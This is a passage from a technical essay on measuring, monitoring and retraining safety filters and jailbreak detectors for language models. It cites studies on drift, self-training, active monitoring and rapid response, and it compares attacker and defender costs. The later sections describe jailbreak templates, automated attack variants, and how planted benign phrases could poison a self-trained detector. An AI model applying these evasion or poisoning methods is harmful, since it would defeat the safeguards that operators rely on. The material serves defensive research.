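When harm is very rare, the formula's estimate is extremely sensitive to the false positive rate. Suppose the judge has the same error rates as the filter, so it marks 0.1009% of conversations as harmful. If the operator uses the true false positive rate of 0.1%, the formula correctly gives 100 harmful conversations a day. If the operator uses 0.099% instead, it gives 211, and with 0.101% it gives a negative number. Measuring the false positive rate accurately enough to rule out those two values would take about 38 million labels.

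Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids having to know the judge's error rates. The judge labels a large sample of *N* conversations, and people label a separate random sample of *n*, which the judge also labels. The estimator is

harmful share = average judge label in the large sample + average of (human label − judge label) in the small one

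The second term estimates the judge's average error and removes it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the result is unbiased for any sample sizes, provided both samples come from the same traffic. But Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) note in *PPI++* that a poor judge can make the result less precise than human labels alone. They multiply the judge's labels by a factor λ, chosen from the data so that a useless judge gets almost no weight. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge must not have learned from the human labels used in the correction.

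Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a rule for how many human labels this saves. The saving is roughly *R*², the square of the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. For very rare harm, their formulas reduce to something simpler:

*R*² ≈ judge's recall × judge's precision

If the operator used the filter's own flags as the judge's labels, *R*² would be 0.9 × 0.009, or 0.008, and the method would save less than 1% of the human labels. It would save none on unflagged traffic, because the filter gives all of those conversations the same label.

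A separate judge can do better. Suppose a judge reads the unflagged traffic, catches eight of the ten daily misses and raises only ten false alarms among almost 10 million conversations. Its precision would be 8 / 18, so *R*² would be about 0.36, and the number of human labels needed would fall from 12 million to about 8 million. To reduce that number to 100,000, the judge's recall multiplied by its precision would have to exceed 99%, which would make it a better filter than the one it was testing.

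Prediction-powered inference is therefore much more useful for common problems, such as estimating how often a chatbot is rude. When the rate of harm is one in 100,000, most of the achievable reduction in human review probably comes from using the judge's score to choose which conversations people read.

### Planted cases and red-team attacks

Developers usually avoid this expense by supplying the harmful examples themselves. An operator can write 138 harmful conversations, send them through the live system and count how many the filter flags. Even with expert labels at $25 each, this costs $3,450, and it measures recall on conversations like these to within five percentage points.

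Planted cases are particularly good for finding faults. If a filter that usually catches 124 of them suddenly catches 90, something has probably broken, perhaps in the software around the model. But the catch rate on planted cases applies to real misuse only if the two are similar. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the planted cases, but 30% of real harmful conversations are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the filter catches only 20% of those. Its true recall is 72.5%, and adding more planted cases of the same kinds would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

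A small set also loses its value if developers keep using it to make decisions. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack detector, itself small, that went through about ten versions. Its developers guided the design with 50 examples written by a language model, and acknowledged that some might repeat publicly known attacks. One version had an F1 of 0.87 on these examples but only 0.67 on 200 examples from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Half of the JailbreakBench examples are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 0.67.

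Red-team attacks are harder to catch than most planted cases, but their results are evidence of how much effort it takes to break a filter. Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That doesn't mean the system would miss only one in 198,000 harmful requests, because many attempts are variations on a method that has already failed, and once a method works, thousands of people can copy it. Ordinary misuse may be easier to catch because most people don't try as hard, but it may also include subjects that the red-teamers weren't asked to test.

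### How guard models do on unseen prompts

Public benchmarks offer thousands of free labelled examples, but a filter may already have been trained on them or on very similar ones.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful aim in a business or research setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy fell much less for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

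These drops are hard to compare because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. The score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which rarely flags anything, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But its recall, calculated from Young's totals, was about 21–22% on the public harmful prompts and 19–27% on the new ones, so the different mix explains most or all of the fall. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, which is a real failure on the new prompts.

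The cause is less certain. Young points out that the filter may have memorised public prompts, or may have learned a style of request that the new prompts didn't use. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. That could be the start of a fraud or an ordinary question, so a filter that allows it hasn't clearly made a mistake.

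*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides stronger evidence about this kind of failure, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Classifiers are usually trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the others. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under the usual method and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

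The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Removing the single-class datasets wouldn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close the gap.

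Testing a filter on a dataset left out of its training requires no extra labels, so developers have little reason not to do it. But the test covers only attacks that someone has already collected, and an attacker who adapts to the filter could do more damage.

Benchmark labels are another source of error. *GLiGuard* examines a sample of its filter's apparent mistakes and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or wrong labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses several language models and human adjudicators to relabel 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets. Relabelling makes the definitions more consistent, but the examples are still public.

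### What the Artificial Analysis comparison measures

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares specialist filters, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models given a classification prompt. It uses 7,232 prompts from three public datasets released in 2023 and 2024.

| Dataset | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts |
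| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | Hand-written prompts, 44% unsafe, with safe ones that contain alarming words |

The comparison is useful for choosing between filters because every filter classified the same prompts, and Artificial Analysis reports recall and false alarms separately as well as the average F1. It also measured delay on similar hardware for every system except OpenAI's. Nvidia, which makes several of the filters, was a partner in the project, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

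The headline score can still rank the wrong filter higher for a service where harm is rare. On a test with XSTest's mix, the filter in the running example would have an F1 of about 0.947. A rival with a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 1% would score slightly higher, at about 0.952, but produce 100,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000. XSTest can't reliably separate the two because it has only 250 safe prompts, of which the first filter would wrongly flag an average of 0.25 and the rival 2.5. ToxicChat has about 4,700 harmless prompts, enough to show the difference, but the average gives the two datasets equal weight, so each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

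Small differences in recall may also be due to chance. ToxicChat contains roughly 350 toxic prompts, so a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about three points either way. For XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, the margin is about four points.

A filter's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the instructions it is given. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each type of filter that needs one, and acknowledges that its version for Google's ShieldGemma 9B covers more than the four categories Google advertises. Young found that the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. A low rank may therefore partly reflect a poor match between the filter and its instructions.

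The test covers single text prompts and leaves out replies, long conversations and agents' use of tools. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to include conversations, tool calls, images and policies supplied at run time. Those additions would cover more of what filters do, but an operator still couldn't use a public test set to find out how many harmful conversations on its own service went unflagged.

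## Keeping a deployed filter up to date

A filter can perform worse in use than in testing from the day it is released, because its training data didn't resemble the service's traffic. It can also get worse later, as users and attackers change what they send. A developer may be able to fix the first problem once, with examples from the service itself, but the second requires new examples for as long as the filter runs.

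### The gap on launch day

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm classifier at IBM on Reddit posts, taking harmful examples from a forum about suicide and harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. The classifier did well on posts held back for testing. The researchers then tried it on 20,000 entries from internal chatbot logs, using only entries that all five annotators had labelled the same way.

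| Measure | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs | Chatbot logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |

Precision fell because self-harm is rare in the logs, even though the false positive rate was lower there than on Reddit. About half the Reddit posts were harmful, compared with only 89 of the 20,000 log entries, a count inferred from the percentages. Even with its Reddit error rates, the classifier would have had a precision of about 20% on the logs. Its main failure was low recall, as it missed 57 of the 89 harmful entries.

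Zhang and Ren hypothesized that machine-written text differs from human writing and that people use chatbots for far more subjects than the two forums covered. To test the first hypothesis, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall dropped from 96% to 70%, although more than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 for similarity in meaning to the original. But a paraphrase can still leave out the part that matters. In one example, the paraphrase of a post labelled as self-harm omitted the line in which the writer says they feel alone. Some of the misses may therefore be reasonable, because the paraphrased text was milder than the original.

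To test the second hypothesis, they ran the classifier on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training set as a third, "neutral" class. The miss rate on the logs fell from 64% to 6.7%. A training set of 40,000 examples, balanced across the three classes, would include about 13,300 false alarms. At the original error rates, finding that many would require scoring about 3.6 million log entries and having people check about 19,000 flagged entries, which would cost $9,500 at the illustrative $0.50 a label. This is affordable because the missing examples were harmless, and a filter finds such examples whenever it raises a false alarm.

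The size of the improvement is harder to trust. Every added log entry was harmless, which should have reduced false alarms but not misses, so the rise in recall may be due more to the new training settings, which were searched for at the same time. The paper also doesn't say whether the log entries used for testing were separate from those used for training.

A threshold can also fail on the day a filter launches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged 11.6–27.2%, depending on which of four models it was protecting. Resetting the threshold on about 1,000 real harmless prompts brought the rate back to 3–5%, but on Llama 2 it also lowered average recall across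 12 attack families from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher recall had depended on a threshold that flagged many more harmless prompts than intended.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

To measure later drift, a developer has to train a classifier on older data and test it on newer data. This practice comes from malware detection, where researchers used to mix samples from several years and split them at random, so a classifier could learn from malware that appeared after the samples it was tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such splits had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99, and tested three classifiers in time order on 129,000 Android apps. An extended version (2024) adds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

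*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a time-ordered test for jailbreak detectors, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real prompts from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled these by hand because the original labels were too unreliable.

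The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. The researchers took 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. They drew ten for each day of the period. Half the time, they chose templates in proportion to their total votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. Otherwise they chose in proportion to how fast the votes were growing, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They then inserted a different harmful request into each template they drew.

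A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The decline is slow, but a 5.5% miss rate is a serious weakness once people know which templates get through.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand would be far too expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts labelled by people.
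2. Let it label every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. Add those prompts to the training set, treating the predicted labels as correct.
4. Retrain on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better than self-training.

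A detector can learn from its own labels as long as each new jailbreak template has enough in common with earlier ones. Suppose a new template combines a familiar instruction to ignore all earlier rules with an unfamiliar fictional character. The detector recognises the instruction and labels the prompt a jailbreak, and retraining on that label teaches it to associate the character with jailbreaks too. It can then catch a later template that keeps the character but drops the instruction.

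The method was much less successful when the researchers started with fewer labels or used a cheaper detector. The table gives recall.

| Setting | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, first month labelled, weekly retraining | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Full model, first week labelled, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
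| Full model, first week labelled, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Smaller model, first month labelled, weekly retraining | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier on an unchanging model, first month labelled, weekly retraining | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last row, self-training made the detector worse. This is discouraging for operators who hope to use self-training to keep a lightweight probe up to date, because a probe has the same design as that detector. Human labels worked well in every setting.

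Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector that was never retrained. In self-training, the detector labels the prompts itself, and it is most likely to mislabel the ones it is uncertain about. Active learning can favour uncertain prompts because a person labels them.

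The result may also depend on how common jailbreaks are. They make up about a sixth of the benchmark but a much smaller share of most traffic. Suppose a week's traffic contains 1 million prompts, 100 of them jailbreaks, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag about 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, so about nine in ten of its new positive labels would be wrong. An operator could have people check all 1,100 for $550 at the illustrative price. The loop would then need human labels, but only for a small fraction of prompts.

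Other features of the benchmark probably also make self-training look easier than it is. Each of the 76 templates appears about 39 times on average, so a detector that catches the first few copies can easily catch the rest. All the attacks are single prompts, written by people and reusable for any harmful request. The researchers also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. Some attackers do adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

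Piet and colleagues also assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. If a change in policy or in the outside world changes the correct label, self-training can't update the detector, because a detector trained on the old policy keeps labelling new prompts by that policy.

The finding that jailbreaks change slowly enough for self-training to work rests on traffic from one year, 2023, when people wrote most of the popular jailbreaks by hand. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer traffic.

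### Testing what a suspect prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on a completely new technique, so they built a second system, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. A general-purpose jailbreak should work for many harmful requests, and the system tests this directly:

1. Check whether the reply to the user's prompt was harmful, using OpenAI's moderation service. If it wasn't, stop.
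2. Have a language model separate the harmful request from the text around it.
3. Replace the request with each of ten known-harmful ones in turn, and send the results to a small model that normally refuses all ten.
4. Count how many different kinds of harm appear in the replies. If there are at least five, flag the original prompt as a jailbreak.

Each of the ten requests asks for a different kind of harm. If the model ignores the new request and answers the original one again, all ten replies contain the same kind of harm and the count stays at one. A high count means the surrounding text also gets the model to answer other harmful requests.

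At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8%. But active monitoring did better on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were not in the benchmark. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG ones, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

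Active monitoring needs no labelled jailbreaks, but it relies on a moderation service trained on labelled examples of harm, and it can miss whatever that service misses. It also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request. Because it starts from a harmful reply, it suits a misuse monitor better than a filter. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show analysts possible new attacks, which the analysts could then add to the detector's training set.

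### How self-training goes wrong

The detector caught only about a tenth of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts combined. If they had arrived in ordinary traffic, about nine in ten would have entered the training set labelled as harmless, and the retrained detector would probably have caught even fewer the following week. Self-training tends to reinforce whichever label the detector gives most often to a new kind of prompt, so detection of a new attack can quickly improve if the detector catches most of the prompts at first, or quickly get worse if it misses most of them.

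Malware researchers call this self-poisoning. *LFreeDA* (2025), which describes a way to adapt malware detectors without new labels, notes that errors can spread rapidly when malware changes sharply. One remedy is to train only on confident predictions, but a detector can give a confident but wrong score to a new kind of attack, as with the water plant request that scored 0.04.

An attacker can also exploit this feedback loop. Suppose someone sends thousands of harmless requests that all open with the same odd phrase. The detector correctly labels them harmless, and after retraining it treats the phrase as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker then puts the phrase at the start of a jailbreak. Checking the labels wouldn't expose this attack, because every planted label is right. Limiting how many training examples can come from one account would force the attacker to use more accounts. An attacker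 who wanted to cause disruption could instead put a common business phrase in obvious jailbreaks, so that the filter learned to block ordinary customers.

*ADAPT* (2025), which describes self-training for malware detectors, acknowledges that attackers could plant samples that make wrong predictions persist, and says that defending against targeted poisoning remains an open problem. The safest course is to use the detector's labels to choose examples for human review, and to have a person confirm each new kind of attack before adding it to the training set.

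### A maintenance routine

Taken together, these results point to a routine in which people label a small part of the traffic and software does most of the searching:

1. Watch unlabelled traffic for signs of change.
2. Have reviewers label a random sample of traffic at regular intervals.
3. Collect new harmful examples from investigations, red-teaming and user reports.
4. Retrain the filter.
5. Test the new version on every known attack family and on recent harmless traffic.
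6. Release it, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

The random audit should follow the same sampling rule and written policy every time. If reviewers read random messages in March but suspicious ones in April, a rise in harmful content may be due only to the change in sampling. The audit labels, like any test labels, have to stay out of the training set. Reviewers will find few rare harms in an audit of practical size, but the audit provides fresh harmless traffic for setting the threshold, and it doesn't depend on what the filter can detect.

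### Signs of change that need no labels

The simplest sign to monitor is the flag rate, which an operator can measure every hour for free. A sudden rise often means that harmless traffic has changed, as it did when news about nuclear weapons set off Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

A steady flag rate doesn't show that a filter still works, because a fall in recall barely changes it. The example filter flags about 10,090 of 10 million conversations a day, and 90 of those flagged are harmful. If a new jailbreak halved its recall, it would flag 45 fewer conversations a day. The daily total would vary by about 100 through chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop.

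Another approach is to look for messages unlike anything in the training set. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of them work, does this for its commercial filter. For each conversation *x*, the software finds the ten most similar training examples *z* and calculates

novelty(*x*) = average of [1 − similarity(*x*, *z*)]

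The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' novelty scores. Even if traffic looked exactly like the training set, this would keep 1% of it, or 100,000 of 10 million conversations. The software therefore groups similar conversations and reports only groups of at least 30. Staff decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. An attacker who sends fewer than 30 similar messages could go unreported.

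Sangfor uses the score to find new subjects, but it still learns about them mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the filter was allowing requests for help with gambling. It considers automatic detection too unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so its staff collect examples from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums.

Retraining only when a novelty signal triggers it is riskier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself whenever a prompt's internal representation looks unfamiliar. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new categories of misinformation, the text looked like ordinary traffic, so the signal never triggered an update and the filter learned neither category. Its F1 on false claims about territorial sovereignty was 18.8, compared with 99.0 for Sangfor's filter after an update.

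A change of attack method can also show up across several prompts when no single one is conclusive. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each incoming attack with every known attack family. For family *k*, the value *p*ₖ is roughly the share of known examples that are at least as unusual for that family as the new prompt. If only one example in 100 is that unusual, *p*ₖ is about 0.01 and −log *p*ₖ is about 4.6. The evidence for a new family is

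evidence = minimum over families *k* of [average of −log *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts]

The software takes the minimum evidence across the known families because prompts from one family always look unusual compared with the others. This minimum is high only if the recent prompts fit no known family. The software raises an alarm when it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

This method was tested on streams of 1,000 prompts in which the attack method changed halfway through. It detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen attack method and raised an alarm in 0.6% of the streams that switched between known ones. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% of the switches to an unseen method. Both versions need labelled examples of the known attack families for setup, but no labels afterwards. New attack methods that closely resembled a known family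 were the hardest to detect. Missing them may not matter much if the filter already catches them because of the resemblance, though an attacker could also imitate a known family to avoid the alarm.

A larger problem is that Qian and colleagues assume a stream of only attacks. In ordinary traffic, something has to pick out the attacks first, and a new jailbreak that the filter misses would never enter the stream. The method seems better suited to monitoring an account already under suspicion.

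### What threat investigations contribute

Investigators who look into a suspicious account can find harmful examples that no filter flagged. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and developed "a tailored classifier" and a new detection method for similar activity. In another case, someone with little technical skill had used Claude to write ransomware and sell it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic responded with new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. It gives no error rates for the classifier or the detection methods.

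According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the investigators belong to the same organisation within Anthropic that maintains its safeguards. This should make it easier to turn a finding into a label. An investigation can also supply the context that a single request lacks. In one influence operation from the September 2026 report, a person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a script that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. An investigator who had seen the whole operation could label all the requests harmful.

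Anthropic expected the operator to return and built detections around the operation's behaviour. These may be hand-written rules rather than trained classifiers. A pattern as regular as a batch of 15 headlines is easy to detect but also easy for the operator to change.

How investigators learned of a case affects what a filter can learn from it. Anthropic found a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia through its internal detections, so its systems already recognised something about that activity. It found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. Cases that come from outside tips are more likely to contain harm that the filter misses.

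A large investigation may yield thousands of harmful conversations, but they vary much less than thousands of conversations from different people. The developer should keep each operation entirely in either the training set or the test set, for the same reason that Fomin held out whole datasets.

### Retraining, regression tests and rollback

Sangfor's updates show how quickly the remaining steps can go once people have confirmed a new threat. Staff supply a description and at least 30 examples, language models expand these into about 4,000 training examples and check them, and the company retrains its filter. One update takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40–90 hours when staff did the work by hand. These times exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take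 over the other, an attack in a language in which the generating models performed poorly.

New threats caused false positives as well as misses. Before the updates, Sangfor's filter caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the updates, recall was above 97% on both and the false positive rate was below 2%. Adding only harmful examples after each incident would have made the false positives on role-play prompts worse.

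Ming and colleagues also found that a filter shouldn't be retrained only on its mistakes. They kept every new example that the old filter got wrong or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones, taking more from whichever label that filter already handled well. Without the easy examples, F1 fell from 98.6 to 90.1 on gambling and from 98.4 to 89.4 on role-play.

Before releasing a new version, the developer has to check that it still catches older attacks. An average score isn't enough, because it can rise even when recall on those attacks falls. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference examples, and when protecting Llama 3 it caught only 0.2% of attacks from one family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the references with examples resembling that family, and recall on it rose to 100%. Average recall on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, but the average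 over all 12 rose from about 72% to 75%. For Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the new family as well, and cut the average for the others from 47% to 10%.

Small changes to the threshold need the same tests. When MTK protected Llama 2, its recall on that attack family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A developer who adjusted the threshold slightly to spare users some false positives could miss most of these attacks without seeing much change in other results.

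Sangfor releases a new version automatically only if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than five points. Because each version is compared with the one before, small losses could add up over many updates. Comparing each version with the best earlier score as well would catch this gradual decline. The losses didn't add up in the six updates that Ming and colleagues followed, where the score on the first new threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2. The rule also doesn't cover general benchmarks. In the update for gambling, F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test set dropped from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered in the next update.

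If a bad version gets through, the operator can switch back to the old one, but it also has to remove the bad examples. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a stored set of past examples feeds every later update, so any corruption in it can affect later versions too. Sangfor trains each version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept, so the next version does not inherit a discarded version's weights, but planted or mislabelled examples would still be in the data. To find them, the operator needs a record of when each example arrived, where it came from and who or what labelled it.

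## Whether labelling costs outgrow attackers' costs

The operator of a filter needs labels, staff time and computing for every update. An attacker with a working jailbreak can have a language model rewrite it thousands of times at very little cost. If each rewrite needed its own label, defenders would eventually run out of money.

Suppose, using invented prices, that an attacker makes 100,000 variants of one attack family at $0.01 each, or $1,000 in all. A defender who has to label every variant at $1 a label (two reviewers at $0.50 each) spends $100,000. If the filter can learn the family from 50 labelled examples, the labels cost $50.

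| | 100,000 variants | 1 million variants |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Defender labels every variant at $1 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Defender needs 50 labels at $1 | $50 | $50 |
| Defender needs 50 expert labels at $25 | $1,250 | $1,250 |

Even if a defender labels everything, their costs grow no faster than the attacker's. When the attacker produces ten times as many variants, both sides' costs rise tenfold, and the defender's remain 100 times as high. That ratio gets worse for the defender only if the price of a variant falls faster than the price of a label. A defender who needs 50 labels pays nothing more for labelling when the attacker adds variants.

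A fuller comparison also includes the cost of inventing the attack and of retraining the filter:

attacker's cost = *F* + *N* × *v*

defender's cost = *k* × *p* + *R*

The attacker pays *F* to invent the family and *v* for each of its *N* variants. The defender pays *p* for each of the *k* labels the filter needs, and *R* to retrain and test it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If *R* is $200 and the attacker copied the method and pays only for variants, the defender spends less than the attacker's $1,000 as long as the filter needs fewer than 800 labels at $1 each. At $25 a label, the limit is 32, so a family that only a chemist can recognise could cost the defender more than the attacker even if the filter learns it from a few dozen labels.

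The $50 cost also applies only if the defender already has 50 examples of the attack. If the filter misses the attack, reviewers have to find them. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, an attacker who sends all 100,000 variants in one day accounts for about 1% of traffic, so reviewers reading at random would need about 5,000 labels to find 50 examples, at a cost of $5,000. If the attacker sends only 1,000 that day, they would need about 500,000 labels, at a cost of $500,000. The fewer variants an attacker sends per day, the more the defender has to spend to find examples.

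Inventing a family costs far more than rewriting it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's filters for weapons questions, supposes that a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's top reward of $26,000 would then pay $520 an hour. If *F* is $26,000, the attacker spends $27,000 in total, 96% of it on inventing the method, while the defender spends $250 on labels and retraining. An attacker who copies a published method avoids the cost of inventing one, but the defender can read the same publication.

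Labels can't undo what happens before the defender notices an attack. If the attacker sends 10,000 variants a day and the defender needs ten days to notice and respond, the campaign is over by then, and the 50 labels only help against the next one. If a new public jailbreak appears every *T* days and each takes *D* days to find and fix, the service is exposed for about *D*/*T* of the time. Before it had much experience of running these filters, Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available 10–20% of the time or less. If each took five days to find and fix, a new one could appear no more often than every 25 to 50 days.

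Someone could accept all this arithmetic and still expect defenders to lose. Language models will keep making variants cheaper and may make new families cheap too, while an expert's hour will cost about as much as before. The attacker also needs only one variant to work when a single success could do great harm.

The opposing argument is that defenders can use the same language models to label examples and generate more of them. Attackers also expose their methods by sharing them, and operators can ban accounts. The answer therefore depends largely on how many examples a filter needs and how much a new attack family costs.

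### Learning a family from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter can learn from a few observed attacks. The tests used six known jailbreak strategies against three chat models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each behind the same input filter, Llama Guard 2. The defence received one to a few successful attacks from each strategy. In a step the paper calls jailbreak proliferation, a language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.

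They compared five ways of using the results. The best was to retrain the filter on the generated attacks and on harmless prompts from WildChat, then set the threshold so that it refused about as often as before. After the filter had seen one example of each attack strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions it hadn't seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Having a language model write text patterns to block also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but much less well on the altered ones.

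Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the generated examples. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers retrained the filter only on the observed examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of generated examples. At the attacker's price of $0.01 each, 6,000 generated examples would cost $60. A more capable generator also helped the best method, though less consistently than generating more examples did.

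This is good evidence that *k* can be very small, but the experiment leaves out the cost of finding the attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise successful jailbreaks after the reply has gone out. They also wrote the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep changing an attack until it beat the new filter. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, so the filter may refuse more often on other traffic.

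Anthropic later tried the method on attacks written by people. It divided about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers by date. Training on generated variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days. The false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought it could correct with more harmless biology examples.

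Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, but the people who wrote the later prompts never faced the retrained classifier, so they could not adapt to it. Many were probably still developing methods they had used in the first half. The training material also came from roughly 8,000 prompts, so the result is weak evidence about whether one example would have been enough.

A twentyfold improvement may also fail to deter an attacker who can automate. Submitting 100,000 variants yields 11,000 harmful replies at about $0.09 each if 11% succeed, and 530 at about $1.89 each if 0.53% succeed. The improved filter prevents most of the harmful replies, but each remaining one is still cheap unless something other than the filter raises the cost of an attempt.

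### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An older project had a much less encouraging result. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on a filter for short pieces of fiction. The filter had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophic mistakes, and they wanted the filter to almost never miss an injury.

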